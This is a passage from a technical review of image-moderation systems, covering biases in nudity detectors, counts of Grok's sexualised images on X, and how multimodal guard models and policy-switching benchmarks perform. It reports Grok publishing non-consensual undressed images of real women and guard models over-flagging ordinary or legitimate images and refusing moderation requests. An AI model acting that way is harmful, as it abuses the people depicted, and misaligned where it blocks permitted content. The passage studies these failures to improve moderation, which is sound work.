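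Leu and colleagues then covered random regions of pictures to find which parts most affected the results of the two CLIP-based classifiers. LAION's detector depended mostly on faces, especially women's. In one photograph, a woman's face influenced the result more than the man beside her, who was showing far more skin. This looks like a fault in the training data. If women's faces are much more common among the unsafe training images than the safe ones, a classifier can lower its training error by treating a woman's face as a sign of pornography.

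The Stable Diffusion filter wrongly flagged images of sausages, bananas and doughnuts, and it was the hole in the doughnuts that triggered the flag. This likely happened because the filter compares each image with fixed concept vectors, some of which apparently lie close to anything with a suggestive shape.

All three classifiers also flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people. In the Google images, LAION's detector flagged 8.4% of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of darker-skinned people. Leu and colleagues advise caution because the lighter-skinned group was about eight times larger. They also reported skin tone and gender separately, so a higher share of women in one group could explain some of the difference.

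Age also affected how often pictures were flagged, though not in the same way for every classifier. LAION's detector flagged 12.3% of the pictures of people aged 15 to 29, 1.2% of those of children under 15, and none of the 223 pictures of people aged 65 or over. The Stable Diffusion filter flagged 9.1% of the pictures of children under 15. Across all three classifiers, many of the flagged children were babies who were naked or wearing only a nappy, and a rule that responds to bare skin will flag such pictures.

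### When the nude is a work of art

Through the campaign group Don't Delete Art, Riccio and colleagues obtained 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had removed. About two thirds were photographs or photorealistic drawings. The researchers treated all 143 as safe, along with 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online collection of mostly older paintings.

| Classifier | Removed artworks flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography flagged |
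|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet's classifier | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

The last column shows that Private Detector is more tolerant of everything, which is why it looks the most tolerant of art. The classifiers also disagreed often. Of the 143 removed works, all three flagged 5 and all three passed 55, so for the other 83, more than half, the outcome depended on which program the operator installed. Riccio and colleagues found the two unanimous groups equally explicit, but the flagged works tended to have a body in the middle of the frame with little around it.

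On WikiArt, NudeNet and Private Detector flagged female nudes more often than male ones (8.3% against 5.5% for NudeNet), while OpenNSFW2 flagged both at about 35%. The artist's style also seems to matter. All three classifiers flagged 11 of the 53 WikiArt nudes by Zinaida Serebriakova and 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani.

Whether these flags are errors depends on the operator's policy. Qu and colleagues took the opposite approach when labelling UnsafeBench, treating explicit content as unsafe even when it is painted, though they call this an open question. Passing a painted nude can therefore lower a classifier's score on UnsafeBench and raise it on Riccio and colleagues' test. Neither result is much use for judging a detector until the operator has decided whether to allow painted nudity.

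### Grok and consent

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. They replied to a woman's post with a request to put her in a bikini, and Grok published the altered picture. Reporters and researchers who tried to count these pictures each used a different definition.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, put Grok's total at 4.4 million images in nine days. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of them, one to find images containing women and one to classify images as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. They cautiously estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The article links to Grounding DINO, an object detector, and to OpenAI's moderation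 service, but doesn't name the models used.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) that there were about 3 million sexualised Grok images over 11 days. In a random sample of 20,000 images, it found that 65% were sexualised, including 101 images of children. Conger and colleagues report that the group counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), the group classified the images with GPT-4.1-mini, a multimodal model.

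In *Grok Unleashed*, written for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to classify clothing, rather than sexual meaning, in another 20,000 images, from a slightly earlier week. The model detected people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions.

The samples are too large for chance to explain a spread from 41% to 65%. The counts covered different dates and, more importantly, measured different things. Some included only women, and some counted a lack of clothes rather than sexual content. None of them measured consent. If a woman asks Grok to show her in a bikini and a stranger asks for the same picture of her, the two files can be identical. Both count as sexualised under the Center's definition, though only the stranger's is abuse.

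Most vision-only nudity detectors would miss some sexualized images entirely. In a bikini picture, NudeNet would detect a covered breast, an exposed belly and perhaps an armpit, none of which normally triggers a flag. Conger and colleagues also describe images of women drenched in fluids or holding bananas and sex toys, and NudeNet has no classes for the fluids or the objects.

The evidence about consent was in the posts and replies around the pictures. Bouchaud found that in 97.5% of the replies that mentioned Grok, the person writing wasn't the author of the original post. This is only a clue that consent was missing, because the figure includes ordinary questions to the chatbot and some people may have had permission. The wording of a request is also a clue. The clearest evidence came from the women themselves. One wrote under a sexualised picture of herself, "I didn't give you my permission".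 X had access to all of this, but a detector that receives only the finished image doesn't.

X eventually barred all users from asking Grok's public account for images of real people in revealing clothes. The rule tests for clothing instead of consent, and clothing is much easier for software to detect. The rule also stops people from altering their own photographs this way, and Grok continued to produce pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

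### Errors that better training could repair

Developers can fix some of these failures using the image alone. They can label sexual acts as well as body parts, add paintings and grids to the training images, and balance the sexes shown in them. Akyon and Temizel want datasets to replace the vague "sexy" label with several layers of labels, so that an operator could allow cleavage but not lingerie. Software that reads text in images could detect a threat written across a photograph, much as Meta's improved system detected the words on cancer posts.

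Retraining a detector doesn't always help with the images it misjudges. Riccio and colleagues retrained their three classifiers on WikiArt nudes and Reddit pornography. All three classified more than 95% of new images from those two sources correctly, but they passed only about 60% of the 143 removed artworks. Private Detector, which had passed 78.5% before retraining, got much worse. The team concluded that visual information might not be enough to tell this kind of art from pornography.

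A simpler explanation is that the classifiers may have learned to tell paint from photography, because the retraining set contrasted mostly paintings with photographs. That would not help with a contemporary nude photograph. The next experiment also weakens the team's conclusion. It used CLIP to compare each image with ten phrases, such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Obscene Nudity", and passed 84.7% of the removed artworks and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes. Riccio and colleagues call the method multimodal, but the phrases were the same for every image, as in the Stable Diffusion filter, so its result for each image still depended only on the pixels. Evidently the pixels held more useful information than the retrained classifiers had extracted. However, the CLIP method caught only 82.8% of the pornography, compared with 95.8% for NudeNet.

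Qu and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained small classifiers on top of CLIP using four fifths of UnsafeBench. The classifiers reached an F1 of 0.859 on the remaining fifth, but averaged 0.752 on five outside collections. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because those collections define unsafe images differently and contain different shares of them. Still, the drop suggests that some of what the classifiers learned was specific to UnsafeBench.

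No amount of training would fix other errors, because they depend on consent, captions or the poster's purpose, which aren't in the image. The operator has to supply more information, ask a person, or write a rule that doesn't depend on that missing information.

### Where detectors work well

Detectors are very good at clear-cut cases. Akyon and Temizel's best network reached an F1 of 0.991 on a dataset with only two labels, safe and adult. LAION's detector has trouble with women's faces, but it flagged only one of the 11,685 photographs without people in Leu and colleagues' control set. A company could use it to screen photos of furniture for sale with hardly any false alarms.

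Small vision-only detectors are also fast. Qu and colleagues spent about $20 and 50 minutes classifying 1,000 images with GPT-4V, and considered it impractical for large collections. GPT-4V is now old and the exact figures are out of date, but researchers studying image generators came to prefer small detectors because of this difference in speed.

An object detector also draws a box around what it finds. A moderator can check the boxed area quickly, and a program can blur only that area.

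Some policies depend only on whether something is visible, such as a gun at a school entrance. If an app for small children bans all nudity, flagging a breastfeeding photograph or a Modigliani nude is correct. The operator still has to deal with drawings and tiny details that the detector misses, but doesn't need to know why someone posted the picture.

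## How multimodal models judge images with their context

A multimodal model converts an image and words into the same kind of data and processes them together. The words can be a caption, a written policy, or a message from someone in the picture. How much they affect the answer depends on the model's training. In some models, they have little effect or make the answer less accurate.

### From an image and a policy to an answer

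If someone posted a photograph of a woman breastfeeding on a park bench to a site that bans sexually explicit images, a filter built on NudeNet would probably flag it. The site could instead use ShieldGemma 2, a guard model that Google fine-tuned from Gemma 3, a general multimodal model with about 4 billion parameters (ShieldGemma Team, 2025).

The program first resizes the photograph to 896 by 896 pixels and divides it into 4,096 square patches. An image encoder, which is a vision transformer, turns each patch into a vector. The vector for the breast can therefore also carry information about the baby's head beside it. The program then averages neighbouring patches in groups of 16 and converts the results into the format that the language model uses for words. That leaves 256 image tokens. (A token is the unit a language model works with, usually a word or part of one.)

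The multimodal models described here represent each region of an image with its own vector, whereas the CLIP-based classifiers compress the whole image into one. They also preserve small details better, though small print can still be lost. In a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, something 100 pixels across shrinks to 22 pixels, compared with 8 in NudeNet's default model.

The prompt comes after the image tokens. It gives the model the role of a policy expert, with an instruction to follow the policy's specific wording. Next is the policy itself, which bans explicit or graphic sexual acts, such as pornography, erotic nudity and sexual assault. The prompt ends with the question of whether the image violates the policy, and the model must start its answer with "Yes" or "No".

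The language model passes this sequence through a stack of layers. In each layer, it can process every word using information from the tokens before it, including image tokens. It can therefore process the words "erotic nudity" using information from the patches that show the breast and the baby. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by how well it would continue the text.

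### Turning "yes" and "no" into a number

A program could simply let the model write its answer and look for the first word. Many guard models instead compare the scores of "yes" and "no", which gives the operator a number to set a threshold on. *Shieldstral* (2026), which introduces a guard model with 3 billion parameters, uses the plainest version of the formula:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

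Here z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no". Suppose they are 1.2 and 2.6 when the operator asks whether the breastfeeding photograph contains sexually explicit content. Then exp(1.2) is 3.32, exp(2.6) is 13.46, and s is 3.32 / 16.78, or 0.20. Shieldstral's threshold is 0.5, so the photograph passes. If the operator instead asks whether the same photograph shows a bare breast, the raw scores might be 3.0 and 1.0, in which case s is 0.88 and Shieldstral flags it.

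ShieldGemma 2 adds two settings, a temperature T and a constant α:

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.15 and "No" 0.60, then with T = 1 and α = 0 the score is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20. Raising T to 2 increases the score to 0.33, while keeping T at 1 and raising α to 0.1 increases it to 0.26. Both changes move the score closer to 0.5, so a threshold chosen under one setting may not suit another.

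The formula compares only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so a score of 0.20 does not mean there is a 20% chance that the image breaks the policy. Probabilities of 0.01 for "Yes" and 0.04 for "No" also give 0.20, though the other 95% might be on the opening words of a refusal. The formula is useful in practice because it gives the operator a score even when the model would have declined to answer.

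Finding the best threshold improves F1 only slightly. In the ShieldGemma Team's own tests, choosing the more likely word instead lowered F1 by 0.8%.

### General models with a written prompt

The easiest design to set up is a general model with instructions for the task, because the operator doesn't have to collect or label any images. One example is LLaVA, an open model that researchers often test. It joins CLIP's image encoder to the language model LLaMA and can answer many kinds of questions about pictures.

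The results depend on how the operator words the prompt. Qu and colleagues tried three prompts on UnsafeBench. GPT-4V's F1 was 0.61 when they only asked whether the image was safe, 0.68 when they also defined unsafe content, and 0.71 when they also told the model to forget its own definition. The gain suggests that GPT-4V had been applying standards from its earlier training. Because the answers came as free text, the team had to train a smaller language model to sort them into safe, unsafe and uncertain.

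A general model can recognise what an image shows and still ignore the policy it is given. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) examined answers from LLaVA-OneVision, the general model on which they built their guard. It generally identified the contents of the pictures, but its explanations didn't refer to the policy, and its assessment didn't change when they changed the rules. The comparison used selected examples and a model from 2024, and newer general models may follow a policy more closely.

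### Guard models

LlavaGuard outputs a rating (safe or unsafe), a category and a written reason in JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read. Its default policy has nine categories, including separate ones for sexual content and nudity, and lists what an image "should not" and "can" contain under each. An operator who wants to allow nudity in medical teaching can move that item from the "should not" list to the "can" list.

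This format separates an image's subject from whether it breaks the rules. When Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard on ImageNet, where Q16 had picked out hundreds of revolvers, it assigned about 36,000 images to its category for weapons and drugs but rated only 11,000 of those unsafe. LlavaGuard therefore doesn't treat every gun as a violation, but nobody has labelled all of these images, so we can't tell how many of its ratings were right.

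LlavaGuard's written reasons may be useful to a moderator, but they don't show how the model reached its ratings. The model produces the rating first and the reason last, and because it writes one token at a time, the reason can't have influenced the rating. People labelled the training images, but software wrote the reasons after receiving the correct rating and category, so the model learned to justify a rating already given. In a later check, people agreed with 88% of LlavaGuard's ratings and 81% of its reasons.

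ShieldGemma 2 scores an image against one policy at a time and normally gives no reason. It comes with three policies, which cover sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence and gore, and the operator sends a separate request for each. A picture of a sexual assault could therefore score highly for both sex and violence, whereas LlavaGuard assigns only the best-fitting category. Operators can write other policies for ShieldGemma 2, but Google fine-tuned it only on those three.

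Guard models from the second half of 2026 accept more kinds of input. Shieldstral, from July, takes any yes-or-no question about an image, a text or both. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, August 2026) introduced an NVIDIA model that reads a user's message, one image, a chatbot's reply and a custom policy together. *PGuard* (November 2026) describes a guard that plugs into the multimodal model already handling the conversation and reads signals from that model's internal layers. The most useful layers differ from model to model, so the guard has to learn which to use in each.

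Many of these models protect chatbots, and a guard trained for conversations may work badly on images without text, such as uploaded photographs. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision caught fewer than 1% of the unsafe images in Helff and colleagues' test. Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner-VL*, found a similar weakness on a different set, where Llama Guard's F1 was 0.005 on images alone and 0.55 on images paired with text.

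### Models that reason before answering

Some guard models write out their reasoning before they give a label, so the reasoning can affect the label. To build GuardReasoner-VL, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 631,000 reasoning steps for 123,000 examples of text, images and text-image pairs. They trained their model to imitate these steps, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

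The second stage used harder examples, each made by merging the images of two existing examples and joining their texts. The new example was labeled harmful if either original was. This teaches the model to find one harmful image among harmless ones, which may help with the image grids that vision-only classifiers often miss.

The reward also depends on length:

r = (r_safety − 1) / min(l, β)²

Here r_safety is 1 if the model judges both the user's message and the chatbot's reply correctly, and 0.5 if it gets one right. The length of the reasoning, l, runs from 0 to 1, and β is a cap. A fully correct answer earns 0 at any length. A half-correct answer earns −8 at a length of 0.25 but −2 at 0.5, if the cap allows it. So training encourages longer reasoning, up to the cap, only on examples the model gets wrong.

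*SingGuard* (SingGuard Team, 2026) describes an Ant Group model that lets the operator choose how much reasoning it does. Its fast mode gives a label and category immediately. Its slow mode checks the policy rule by rule, marks each rule as hit, not hit or not applicable, and then gives a reviewed answer. A hybrid mode first answers "safe" or "unsafe" and calculates its confidence from the probabilities of those two words, much as Shieldstral does with "yes" and "no". It continues to reasoning only if the confidence is below a threshold.

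In the slow mode, the model's first word can bias its reasoning. The SingGuard Team warn that after writing "unsafe", the model may justify that word instead of checking the policy. To reduce this bias, they left the first word out of the reinforcement-learning update and rewarded the final answer, so that training could favour reasoning that corrected a wrong first word.

Reasoning doesn't reliably make a guard model more accurate. Singh and colleagues measured an average F1 of 0.85 on custom policies both with and without reasoning, and they recommend the direct mode, which skips it, when speed matters. A better reason to use reasoning is that it lets a moderator see which rule the model applied and spot an obvious mistake.

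### Training a model to depend on the policy

A model may not use the policy in its prompt. If every training picture of an assault has the label "unsafe", the model can learn to connect assaults with that word and ignore the policy. Qu and colleagues designed the training of PerspectiveVision, their fine-tuned version of LLaVA, to prevent this.

Each training example consists of an image, a prompt that lists unsafe categories, and the correct answer. For every image, the team randomly removed some irrelevant categories from the list and shuffled the rest, so the model couldn't rely on a fixed order. They then added examples with flipped labels. They took an unsafe image, listed only categories that it didn't violate, and changed the correct answer to "safe". A photograph of a man kicking someone on the ground might appear twice:

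| Categories in the prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Violence, sexual, hate | Unsafe: violence |
| Spam, deception, health | Safe |

A model that ignored the prompt would give the same answer to both examples and get one wrong. To get both right, a model has to compare the picture with the list. The team also added examples with the rarer answer, so that the model couldn't gain by favouring the more common one.

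PerspectiveVision was also much harder to fool with faint noise than the original LLaVA. Across four kinds of noise, it stayed correct on 95% of the UnsafeBench images it had classified correctly, compared with about 70% for LLaVA. But Qu and colleagues didn't test how it responded to the same image under a different list, so their results don't show how well label flipping achieved its main purpose.

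Label flipping is also fairly crude, because it switches whole categories on or off. It can teach a model to pass nudity when the policy doesn't mention sex, but it can't teach the model to allow nudity only in a lesson on breast cancer. A model could also learn to answer "safe" whenever the policy looks unusual.

Helff and colleagues addressed that danger with two kinds of altered policy. One permits the category that the image violates, which changes the answer to "safe". The other permits up to three unrelated categories and leaves the answer "unsafe". LlavaGuard therefore had to learn which category an exception covered, because the presence of an exception did not determine the answer.

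The SingGuard Team edited the safety rules, narrowing some, widening others and adding exemptions. They then relabelled the same content to match, so a safe image could become unsafe or an unsafe one safe. Shieldstral's developers varied the question, pairing an image with questions about the category it violates and about closely related ones. About 30% of their image questions are reversed, such as "Is this image safe from violence?", so the model can't learn to equate "yes" with "unsafe".

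Training a model on too narrow a task can weaken abilities it already has. Xu and colleagues report that training with only one question per image made models worse at both understanding pictures and following policies. For SafeVision, they wrote six question-and-answer pairs for each image. Testing the same image under different policies can show whether a model follows the policy it is given. Song and colleagues, for example, include a nude image that a context-sensitive policy permits and a stricter family policy blocks.

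### Which context each design can use

The table compares the designs on the five kinds of context. A "yes" means the model receives the information in a usable form, though it may still misjudge it.

| Context | General model with a prompt | LlavaGuard | ShieldGemma 2 | Nemotron 3.5 and SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and relationships | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Words inside the image | Yes, if legible | Yes, if legible | Not when harm comes from words and picture together | Yes, if legible |
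| Caption or conversation | Yes, if supplied | No separate input | Not designed for conversations | Yes, if supplied |
| Consent, age, identity, purpose | Only if supplied as text | Only what the policy states | Only what the policy states | Only if supplied as text |
| Policy in force | Yes, but may ignore it | Yes, trained on altered policies | Yes, but fine-tuned on three | Yes, trained on custom policies |

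Long reasoning can help a model combine the evidence it has, but it can't supply missing facts such as consent. In the Grok case, a general model could have taken the women's objections into account only if the operator had put their replies in the prompt. Supplying text also creates a risk, because someone who posts abuse might mislead the model with a caption that calls it educational.

A model can read both a caption and a picture and still miss what they mean together. Shieldstral's training data labels a pair unsafe if either half is unsafe, and GuardReasoner-VL's joined examples follow a similar rule. Neither rule covers a harmless photograph and a harmless sentence that together make a threat, like the pairs Cui and colleagues collected. Shieldstral's rule would label such a pair safe. The SingGuard Team, by contrast, created training examples by splitting a harmful intention between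 an image and a text so that each looked innocent alone.

Some multimodal models can't process a sequence of video frames together. Nemotron 3.5, for example, reads only one image at a time. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) compared guard models on tasks that combined text and video, but gave Nemotron 3.5, SingGuard and Shieldstral only the text. The model in *OmniGuard* (2025) accepts any combination of text, images, video and audio, and returns a label, the violated categories and a written explanation. It could in principle tell a slap from a high five using the frames that follow.

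### Recognising harm but calling it safe

In *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025) tested whether models that recognise something harmful also judge it to be harmful. They showed eight multimodal models 1,567 unsafe images of 75 concepts, including assault and sexual harassment. They first asked each model to choose what an image showed from four options. Then they asked questions such as whether the image was safe to view on social media.

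LLaVA-7B chose the right concept 93% of the time but called only 37% of the images unsafe. When given written descriptions of the concepts instead of pictures, it called 94.5% of them unsafe. All eight models did better with words than with pictures, calling 81% to 95% of the written concepts unsafe but only 14% to roughly 70% of the images.

The multiple-choice test probably exaggerates how much the models notice by themselves, because the correct option names the harm and the three wrong ones come from unrelated categories. One image of cyberbullying contained the words "You Loser." When asked whether the image was safe, LLaVA wrote about the person and the laptop but overlooked the insult, failing to connect the text with the question.

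More training can narrow the gap. Qu, Backes and Zhang used reinforcement learning to raise the share of unsafe test images that LLaVA-7B caught from 51% to 88%. But the share of safe images it wrongly flagged also rose, from 4% to 8%, even though these were ordinary ImageNet photographs that should have been easy to classify. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do much better.

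Google's ShieldGemma 2 has a related limit. The ShieldGemma Team say that judging harm from a picture and its embedded words together is beyond the model's scope. A threat written across a photograph of a front door is one example. An operator could extract the words with separate software, but would still need a person or another model to judge them together with the photograph.

### When innocent context increases flagging

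Context can also make a model more likely to flag an image when it should make it less likely. Qu, Backes and Zhang asked three models about the same images in situations where showing them would be acceptable. For example, they asked whether a Confederate flag would be appropriate in a historical documentary about extremist movements.

LLaVA-7B rejected about 74% of the images in these legitimate settings, compared with 37% when no specific setting was given. The other two models, InstructBLIP-7B and InternLM, also rejected more images when the question described an acceptable use. Words such as "extremist" probably pushed the models towards "unsafe", whatever the rest of the sentence meant. If so, a caption about breast cancer or sexual harassment could make models more likely to reject the posts it should help them accept.

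### Refusals, vague answers and invented details

Developers train general models to decline harmful requests, and a moderation request can trigger the same behaviour. In the multiple-choice test, 33.4% of answers were refusals or named no option. Some came from weaker models confused by the wrong options, so not all of them were refusals. Qu, Backes and Zhang left these answers out of the recognition scores, but counted refusals as "unsafe" when they asked the models for a safety judgement.

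Treating a model's refusal as a flag is reasonable when the image is obviously explicit. But it also flags any harmless image that triggers a refusal, such as a medical photograph, and gives the moderator no category or reason.

A safety-trained model might also describe a sex act vaguely, for example as two people sharing an intimate moment. If a filter then searches that description for explicit words, it will miss the image. It is unclear how often this happens. Asking the model about a specific rule and reading the scores it assigns to "yes" and "no" makes the system less dependent on the model's wording.

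Multimodal models can make factual errors that a detector that only draws boxes wouldn't. When asked about the Confederate flag, LLaVA-7B misidentified it as the national flag of the United States, described it as in good condition, and classified the image as safe for social media. The same fault could lead a model to mistake a phone for a gun, or a struggle for a hug. A fluent explanation can make such an error more convincing to a moderator who doesn't check the image.

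### Flagging too much

Some multimodal models flag far too many images. On the ShieldGemma Team's internal violence test, GPT-4o mini had a recall of 100% but a precision of only 40.2%. Since 32% of the images broke the policy, these figures imply that it flagged about 80% of all the images and about 70% of those that complied with it. The policy bans only shocking, sensational or gratuitous violence, so GPT-4o mini may have been applying a broader rule. Google generated the test images and labelled them under its own policy, which may have favoured ShieldGemma 2 in comparisons, but the low precision still shows how poorly a general model can apply a specific policy.

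Specialised guards can block much less everyday material. *PGuard* reports that Llama Guard 4, a newer version of Meta's guard, blocked an average of 0.47% of harmless requests with images across three collections. A low rate doesn't show that a guard catches harmful content, since a guard that blocked nothing would score zero.

Nemotron 3.5 wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless images across three collections of exam questions, documents and diagrams. Most of these errors were on forms and scanned pages, which Singh and colleagues think resemble private information. A nudity detector would not have flagged a tax form, because it can't read text.

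## Judging the same image under different rules

A vision-only detector gives a picture the same score on every site, but the correct answer depends on each site's policy. Song and colleagues wrote 28 policies, five of them on violence, to test whether models can adjust to different rules. The table shows how those five apply to a news photograph of a badly wounded civilian and a gory scene from a video game.

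| Policy | News photograph | Game scene |
|---|---|---|
| General social media | Pass | Pass |
| Schools and children | Block | Block |
| News archive | Pass | Block |
| Game store | Block | Pass |
| Adults only | Pass | Pass |

Suppose a detector gives each picture a single violence score. The news archive needs the game scene to score above its threshold and the photograph below it, while the game store needs the reverse. The detector ranks the two pictures in only one order, so it can't satisfy both sites, even if each chooses its own threshold.

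Most test sets give each image only one label, so they can't show whether a detector applies the policy. A paired test uses the same image under two policies that require opposite answers, so a detector that ignores the policy can't get both right.

### Edited pictures and five policies

In March 2026, *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* introduced SafeEditBench, the set of 62 image pairs judged under five policies. The team, from Fudan University, Tencent and Peking University, took unsafe images from LlavaGuard's test set and used Google's image editor, Nano Banana, to change only the offending detail, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled the images under each policy. A model therefore has to notice a small visual difference as well as follow the rules.

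Google's Gemini wrote the policies, some of them deliberately odd. Level 3 resembles an ordinary platform's rules, banning nudity but exempting breastfeeding, mastectomy scars and medical teaching. Level 5 belongs to an imaginary theocracy that forbids nude statues and any picture of a kiss. The share of unsafe images rises from zero at level 1 to 59% at level 5.

The table gives accuracy at level 1 and F1 at the other levels, all as percentages. F1 has no meaning at level 1 because nothing is unsafe there.

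| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.4 | 0 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 0 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 68.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49.2 | 16.7 | 31.8 | 66.1 | 64.6 |

The level 1 policy allowed every image, so a model that called everything safe would score 100% there and zero at every other level. Llama Guard came close to this, catching unsafe images only at level 4. GLM-4V-9B, a general multimodal model, erred in the opposite direction and flagged every image at level 1.

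The high scores at level 5 don't show that the models use the policy, because flagging every image there would give an F1 of about 74, higher than any of these models scored. At level 2, few images are unsafe, so all the models score low. SafeEditBench also scores each policy separately, so a model can get credit without ever classifying the same image correctly under two policies.

### What happened when guards learned one policy

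QwenGuard-7B belongs to the LlavaGuard family but is built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* compares it with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, and with the paper's own guard, SafeGuard-VL. The last column averages the scores from four tests of general visual ability.

| Model | LlavaGuard's test | UnsafeBench | SafeEditBench | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
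| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.1 | 41.7 | 48.7 | 56.9 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 84.6 | 43.6 | 32.8 | 36.0 |
| SafeGuard-VL (reinforcement learning only) | 71.8 | 62.4 | 45.6 | 57.0 |

QwenGuard fell from 84.6 on LlavaGuard's test to 43.6 on UnsafeBench. Overfitting to one policy doesn't explain the whole drop, because the general model also dropped 15 points between the two tests, which define unsafe images differently. Compared with the general model, QwenGuard scored 27 points higher on LlavaGuard's test, 2 points higher on UnsafeBench and 16 points lower on SafeEditBench. Its training included altered policies, but they all used the same nine categories, so it was trained on exemptions but not on unfamiliar rules.

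QwenGuard also lost some ability to follow instructions. When asked how many cars were approaching and given three possible answers, it returned a safety assessment instead of choosing one. On BLINK, a visual test, it scored 12.1, compared with 54.7 for the general model. The score may understate its ability to recognize what the pictures showed, because a response that doesn't choose an answer gets no credit.

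The team fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each on a single level, to isolate the effect of training on one policy. The copy trained on level 1, where every correct answer is "safe", scored zero on the other four levels. Reinforcement learning on the same level avoided that collapse, but it raised level 1 accuracy only from 47.5% to 50%, so part of its apparent stability is due to how little it changed the model.

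The full training recipe for SafeGuard-VL has two stages. In the first, the model learns to describe unsafe images without classifying them. Qwen2.5-VL writes captions for about 100,000 such images but tends to leave out the explicit details. A more permissive model, Gemma 27B, adds the missing details, and Qwen2.5-VL then trains on the corrected captions. The second stage uses reinforcement learning on LlavaGuard's training images, with a policy in the prompt and a reward for the correct label.

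The version in the table skipped the first stage so that it had the same training data as QwenGuard. It kept its general abilities and became much better at recognising unsafe images, but it scored slightly below the untrained model on SafeEditBench. When the team also trained it on edited image pairs, it reached 49.4, less than one point above the untrained model. This is weak evidence that the training taught the model to follow new policies.

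### The Policy Shift Score

Song and colleagues published PolicyShiftBench in July 2026. It has 2,000 cases made from 265 images, and for all but three of the images, the correct answer is "pass" in some cases and "block" in others. Each prompt contains seven policies, one each for nudity, violence, regulated goods, brands, cultural taboos, privacy and text in images. The correct answer is "block" if any of the seven forbids the image.

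To calculate the Policy Shift Score, the team groups cases that share an image and a risk category. Within each group, they pair every case that should pass with every case that should be blocked:

group score = pairs with both answers right / all such pairs

The Policy Shift Score is the average of the group scores, so an image that appears under many policies counts the same as one that appears under a few.

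For example, each of the two pictures in the first table should pass under three policies and be blocked under two, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 pairs per picture. A model that blocks everything gets all four "block" cases right and all six "pass" cases wrong. Its precision is 0.40, its recall is 1.00 and its F1 is 0.57, which looks reasonable. But its shift score is zero because it gets one answer wrong in every pair.

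Suppose another model makes only one mistake, allowing the news photograph under the game store's policy. It therefore fails three of the photograph's six pairs, which gives the photograph a group score of 0.5. The game scene's group score is 1, so the shift score is 0.75, even though nine of the ten answers are right.

Half of the cases in PolicyShiftBench should be blocked. The table includes two baselines calculated from that share, one for always blocking and one for tossing a coin. A coin toss gets both answers in a pair right a quarter of the time. All figures are percentages.

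| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Shift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always block | 50.0 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 4.5 |
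| SafeGuard-VL (reinforcement learning only) | 53.4 | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| People | 89.0 | 90.1 | – |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B had a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but its shift score was only 3.2, compared with 45.5 for GPT-5.4. The specialised guards scored far below random guessing because they usually gave the same answer whatever the policy. SafeGuard-VL had a much higher F1 than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was trained from, but a slightly lower shift score. Consistent with its results on SafeEditBench, the training made it flag more without making it more responsive to the rules.

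GPT-5.4 erred mostly by letting through pictures it should have blocked. Its accuracy and F1 together imply that it blocked about 44% of the cases it should have blocked and about 9% of those it should have passed.

Human reviewers scored well above every model, though they came from an internal audit and may have known this kind of task well. Reviewers who could see the benchmark's answers judged 95% of them reasonable, so even a perfect reader of the policies might not score 100%.

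### How PolicyShiftGuard learned to switch

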